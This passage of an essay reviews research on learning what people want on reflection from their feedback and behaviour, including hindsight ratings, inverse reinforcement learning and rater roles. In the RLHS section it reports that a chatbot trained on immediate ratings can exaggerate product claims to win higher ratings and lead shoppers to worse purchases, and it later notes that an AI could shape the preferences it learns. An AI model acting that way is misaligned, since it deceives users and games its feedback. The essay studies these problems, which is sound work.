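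Some results from the other studies fit this. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions lost their appeal over the month, but participants never found them more helpful than the cold ones. A developer who had asked only about helpfulness would have had no reason to make the AI warmer. In PRISM, people gave higher scores to answers that kept to the topic and lower scores to ones that broke off or repeated themselves, which are defects readers can see for themselves.

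People can rate answers consistently and still be wrong. The people who had adopted false beliefs might have passed all of those tests, giving the same reassurance a thumbs up every day, however it was worded, and acting on it as well. The midnight viewer can tell whether an assistant has answered her question about one more episode, so her rating is good evidence of that. But if she also gives a thumbs up every night to being told that she has earned another episode, the developer learns only that she reliably enjoys hearing it at midnight.

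## How could feedback capture what people want on reflection?

A developer can ask the midnight viewer to think before she gives a thumbs-up, or ask her the next day whether she stands by it. The developer can also work out from her behaviour what she would want on reflection, or rely less on her preferences and write down how a good assistant should treat her.

### Asking people to think first

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a system that interviews a person before it builds a reward model for her. In their first study, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple computer game behaved respectfully as it picked apples among orchards with different owners. Each participant explained her verdict on a few examples. A language model then suggested which features she seemed to be relying on and which others she might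 consider, and she replied that they mattered to her or that they didn't. Next, the system asked her about the example it was least sure of, using this measure of uncertainty:

U = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

U is 1 if the system gives the two verdicts equal probability, and 0.2 if it gives them 90% and 10%. At the end, a language model uses the whole conversation to predict how she would judge new examples.

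In a second study, researchers asked nine people about dilemmas involving driverless cars. Across the two studies, the predictions were 9 to 12% more accurate than those of a similar system that collected explanations without a reflective conversation.

This result is harder to interpret because participants judged the test examples after the conversation. If the language model's suggestions led someone to start caring about who owned each orchard, the system would be scored as accurate for predicting an opinion it had helped to form. Good questions do change people's minds, but the accuracy figures don't distinguish participants who worked out what they thought from those who adopted the model's idea.

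People describe their preferences less well without help. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The agent's choices could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write clearly. An agent that saw only a person's earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of her later ones, while an agent that saw only her instructions predicted 71%. Just two earlier choices were as useful as the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, they worked about as well as the choices, so people seem to have trouble putting their preferences into words.

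Letting people pick how to convey their preferences would not help much. About half the subjects conveyed their preferences better through choices and a quarter through instructions, but when they had to decide which agent should act for them, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

People can also be wrong about what drives their preferences. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which they would rather have an AI draft. The effort an email required had a large effect on their choices, and its urgency had almost none on average. Yet participants ranked urgency first among the reasons for their choices. A rule based on these rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 61.3% for a rule based on behaviour and 58.9% for one that gave every feature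 equal weight.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which seems too strong. Participants ranked urgency only slightly ahead of effort, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, and the differences in accuracy are small.

Both experiments also score a method by how well it predicts further choices, so an instruction counts as a failure whenever the person who gave it doesn't follow it. In the lottery experiment, choices had the largest advantage over instructions among people who often showed the kind of inconsistency that Savage found in his own preferences and decided to correct. An agent that copies such inconsistencies can score higher than one that follows the person's considered instructions. The experiments therefore show that choices predict later choices well, but not that they are a better guide than instructions to what people want on reflection.

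### Asking again later

Another approach is to ask people for a rating after they find out what happened. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tested a browser extension that does this in everyday use. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about holidays rates the conversation when it ends. If the extension later detects a booking confirmation in her email, it asks whether she would now rate the conversation differently.

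Eight people used it for two weeks, and 71 of their 182 conversations received a second rating. When people changed their rating of how much they trusted an answer, they mostly lowered it. The evidence for a change in trust was weak (p = 0.045), and the researchers compared several qualities, so this could easily be chance. Participants gave reasons such as having checked other sources. Correcting factual mistakes is useful, but it doesn't show that they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

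A developer also has to ask about particular occasions. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports how much 21 people regretted each of their social media sessions over one week, 1,445 sessions in total. About 20% of the variation in regret came from stable differences between people. The other 80% came from differences between sessions by the same person, though some of this was probably imprecise rating. Someone who says in general that she regrets using social media therefore tells a developer little about which sessions she regrets.

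Waiting for real consequences is slow, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm just to collect their ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences instead. Their main example is a chatbot that advises shoppers. If a shopper rates the advice before her purchase arrives, her rating depends on what she expects, and the chatbot can raise her expectations by exaggerating. In their method, a language model simulates her purchase and how it turns out, and the rating comes afterwards. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so exaggeration can't make the outcome look better, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

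Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings. They scored each shopper's decision as −1 if she bought something that didn't meet her requirement and 0 if she bought nothing. If she bought a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. Someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 would score 0.8. Two hundred people then tried one chatbot or the other.

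| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally, although one led them to much worse decisions. This is strong evidence that hindsight can correct errors that immediate ratings miss. But the training ratings came from a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with human ratings.

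The task was also unusually easy to judge, because the researchers told each shopper what she needed, such as a particular screen resolution. The viewer who stays up late has no such requirement to check her choice against. A simulated morning would show her that she will be tired, which she already knows, and she would still have to decide whether the episode was worth it. Feedback given in hindsight also partly reflects luck, since someone who loses a sensible bet may unfairly blame whoever recommended it.

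### When the answers differ

People may answer differently when a developer asks them the same question twice. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Their results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated comparisons between 6 and 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

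Some participants considered fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them or become tired of answering. Others varied without any clear pattern. AI models made 5 to 16% more errors in predicting the answers of unstable participants.

Averaging a person's answers reduces the effect of random slips but can hide a change of mind. Suppose someone chooses patient A in the first three sessions and patient B in the last two. The average is a 60% preference for A, even though she may have been certain every time and now favours B. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow a change that reflects new values and ignore one that comes from tiredness or inattention. This seems right, but a record of choices doesn't show which kind of change occurred. A developer could show people both answers and ask which they stand by, as Nielsen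 and Rehbeck did with lotteries.

### Modelling temptation

A developer can build a theory of lapses into the program that interprets people's behaviour, instead of asking them about their lapses. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the general task of inferring what someone values from what she does. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) applied it to people who discount the future hyperbolically.

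In one of their examples, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A consistent planner who preferred doughnuts would have gone to another branch closer to where she started, and one who preferred the café would have kept walking. Alice's behavior makes sense if she prefers the café but is what O'Donoghue and Rabin call naive, meaning that she did not expect the doughnuts to be so tempting up close. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

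The program considers many possible people, who differ in how much they value each restaurant, how steeply they discount the future and whether they foresee their lapses. It assumes that each of them chooses an action with a probability proportional to

e^(α × expected utility)

where α measures how reliably the person picks what seems best to her. If α is 0, she chooses at random. The program then gives more weight to the possible people who would probably have behaved as Alice did.

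Accounting for time inconsistency can reverse the conclusion drawn from counting choices. In one example, someone chooses doughnuts twice and the café once. A program that accounts for time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, while a version that doesn't infers a preference for doughnuts.

A probability of 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss, and it depends on the program's assumption about how often people choose at random. The same limit applies to the midnight viewer. Suppose a program is given that her β is 0.7 and that the episode is worth 10 to her. When she watches it, the program can infer only that sleep is worth less than about 14.3. To infer that sleep is worth more than 10, it also needs evidence that she had planned to sleep.

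Inferring what she wants also requires knowing what kind of planner she is. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) adds a *resolute* type, who always keeps to the preferences she started with. Naive, sophisticated and resolute people behave identically if they discount the future exponentially, but may behave differently otherwise.

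Evans and colleagues found that human judges also explained Alice's route by temptation, although the judges had already seen evidence that she liked the café. Their agreement suggests that the program captures how people ordinarily interpret one another, but it doesn't show that Alice would want the café on reflection. The program treats the value she places on each restaurant before any discounting as her preference, much as the long-run criterion does. Its designers therefore decided in advance that the extra appeal of a nearby doughnut would not count.

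### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Could a program avoid such assumptions if it watched someone for long enough? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it could not. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose the viewer presses play every night. Here are two explanations:

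- She wants to watch, and she always does what she wants most.
- She wants to sleep, and she always does what she wants least.

Both explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, and they would still fit after a thousand nights. So would the explanation that she wants nothing and presses play anyway. Any reward function can be paired with some planner that would produce exactly what she does. Without further assumptions, whatever a machine does on her behalf could turn out at least half as bad for her as the worst possible mistake.

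The second explanation is absurd, but preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express it. By this measure, the explanation that she always does what she wants least is about as simple as the explanation that she always does what she wants most, because reversing both her wants and her planner takes only two minus signs. The same reversal works on any realistic account of her, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether she values sleep or hates it.

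Preferring simplicity may even count against the realistic account. To describe a person's errors fully, a program has to specify how strong each one is and when it occurs. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program in which people want whatever they do can leave out such details. Armstrong and Mindermann give examples to support their conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, but they do not prove it.

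Recording the viewer's words as well as her actions would not solve the problem, because speech is also behaviour. "I wish I had gone to bed" is evidence of a mistake only if people usually mean such remarks. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this *normative*. People rely on them whenever they judge that a friend has acted against her own wishes, and they often agree with one another. A developer can rely on them too, but has to choose which ones to make and can't test them against behaviour alone.

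### Learning preferences about preferences

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes letting people's higher-order preferences determine what counts as a bias. An AI would start with the preferences revealed by someone's choices, then correct for an influence on her decisions only if she endorsed treating it as a bias. It would correct for influences she rejects, such as prejudice, and for failures to meet standards she wants to meet, such as consistency over time.

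Suppose the viewer rejects the extra weight she gives to whatever is immediate. The AI would remove that weight and conclude that she wants to sleep. If she were happy to live for the moment, it would keep her ranking as it is. The program Evans and colleagues built assumed that everyone's present bias is an error, but this one would not.

Armstrong notes that people may also need preferences about these standards. Most people would accept that their choice between two desserts shouldn't depend on a third they don't order. But someone who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake would choose a different slice if the largest were gone. She can endorse the general standard and still want an exception for good manners. Armstrong allows for three levels of preferences above the ordinary ones and, for simplicity, assumes that higher levels always override lower ones.

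Bruckner's objection to Mele's suggestion also applies to that assumption. The man on holiday wishes he had better taste, so an AI that always followed the higher preference would replace the trashy series he had looked forward to with something he would enjoy less. Armstrong would like to weigh the levels of preference against each other, but doesn't know how.

He also worries that an AI could influence the preferences it is trying to learn. One precaution is to use only records the AI could not have affected, such as a person's behaviour over the past year. But people rarely state their higher-order preferences, so the AI might have to work out what they would have endorsed if asked, and its choice of questions could influence the result. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research from 1983 in which changing only the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. For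 example, if an AI asked the viewer about her patients before asking about television, she might reject her wish to stay up more firmly than if it had first asked what she did for fun.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that measuring preferences helps to create them. They want developers to judge an AI partly by how it changes people's preferences over months and years, and to favour changes that people endorse on reflection and that don't result from manipulation. This would give developers a reason to look for gradual effects, such as the growing attachment that Kirk and colleagues found. But a person may endorse a change only because it has already happened, so developers would still have to decide whether to trust the person's earlier or later judgment.

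### Roles and written principles

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that a general-purpose assistant should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They point out that a person's preferences change, conflict from one context to another and depend on values and reasons that a single score can't represent. They think learning from preferences is suitable for narrow tasks, but that a general assistant should follow standards for its role that the people it affects have agreed on.

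People already treat many human roles this way. A pharmacist can warn a customer about a dangerous combination of drugs without first discovering her deepest preferences. If honesty is part of an assistant's role, the assistant should tell the viewer that another episode will leave her tired, even if she would rate a more encouraging answer higher.

An assistant's role gives less guidance when honest assistants could reasonably behave differently. Part of the job is to help people do what they want, so the assistant still needs some way to decide what that is. For example, a rule that assistants should encourage independence would suit the man who wishes he could write difficult messages without Claude, but it would annoy the divorced man who has thought it over and prefers to get help.

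*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out Anthropic's principles for Claude, says that people may rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". A user who needs some code, for example, may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can provide it. The situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid flattery and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, while respecting people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

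In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to making its models serve users' benefit, not revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

These principles reject engagement as a goal in itself, but applying them requires the same judgments that make reflective preferences hard to measure. Someone has to decide whether another hour with an assistant benefits a user, or whether a man who asks for help with a message would endorse his reliance if he thought about it. If he has never mentioned wanting to write messages without help, Claude has to guess. Askell and Carlsmith also acknowledge that Claude may not behave as Anthropic intends, so the text is better evidence of the company's aims than of what users receive.

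### What the answer is for

Developers still need human judgments to apply such principles, and what they should ask people depends on how they will use the answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who rate an AI's responses. In the *extension* role, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the *evidence* role, they help the designers learn something, such as a fact or what the public thinks. In the *authority* role, they have some right to decide how the system should behave.

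Suppose an assistant has told the viewer that she deserves another episode. A developer could ask raters about this answer in several ways.

| Role | Possible question | Who should answer | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does the answer break our rule against flattery? | People who know how the designers apply the rule | Some raters have misread the rule |
| Evidence about a fact | Is a late night likely to impair her work? | People with relevant knowledge | Some raters are wrong |
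| Evidence about opinion | Would most people find the answer patronising? | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Opinion may really be divided |
| Authority | Should an assistant be allowed to give this answer? | A representative group | The group needs a fair way to decide |

Confusing these roles can lead a developer to discard good data. If the aim is to learn what the public thinks, a rater who disagrees with the majority may be reporting a real minority view, and removing her as unreliable would distort the result. The designers can overrule her if the aim is to apply a company rule. Coyne recommends dividing ratings into separate questions and choosing the appropriate role for each.

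Coyne thinks that a single rater has no authority over how a public system behaves, but that a representative group might. A person using her own assistant, however, has an authority over her own evenings that a panel of strangers lacks. Her thumbs-up at midnight is evidence of what she enjoys, and a rating the next day is evidence of whether she is glad she followed the advice. A developer can weigh either rating against other evidence. If she tells the assistant at noon not to encourage her to stay up after eleven, she is deciding how it should treat her, and she can change that decision. The assistant can follow her instruction without predicting her later ratings.
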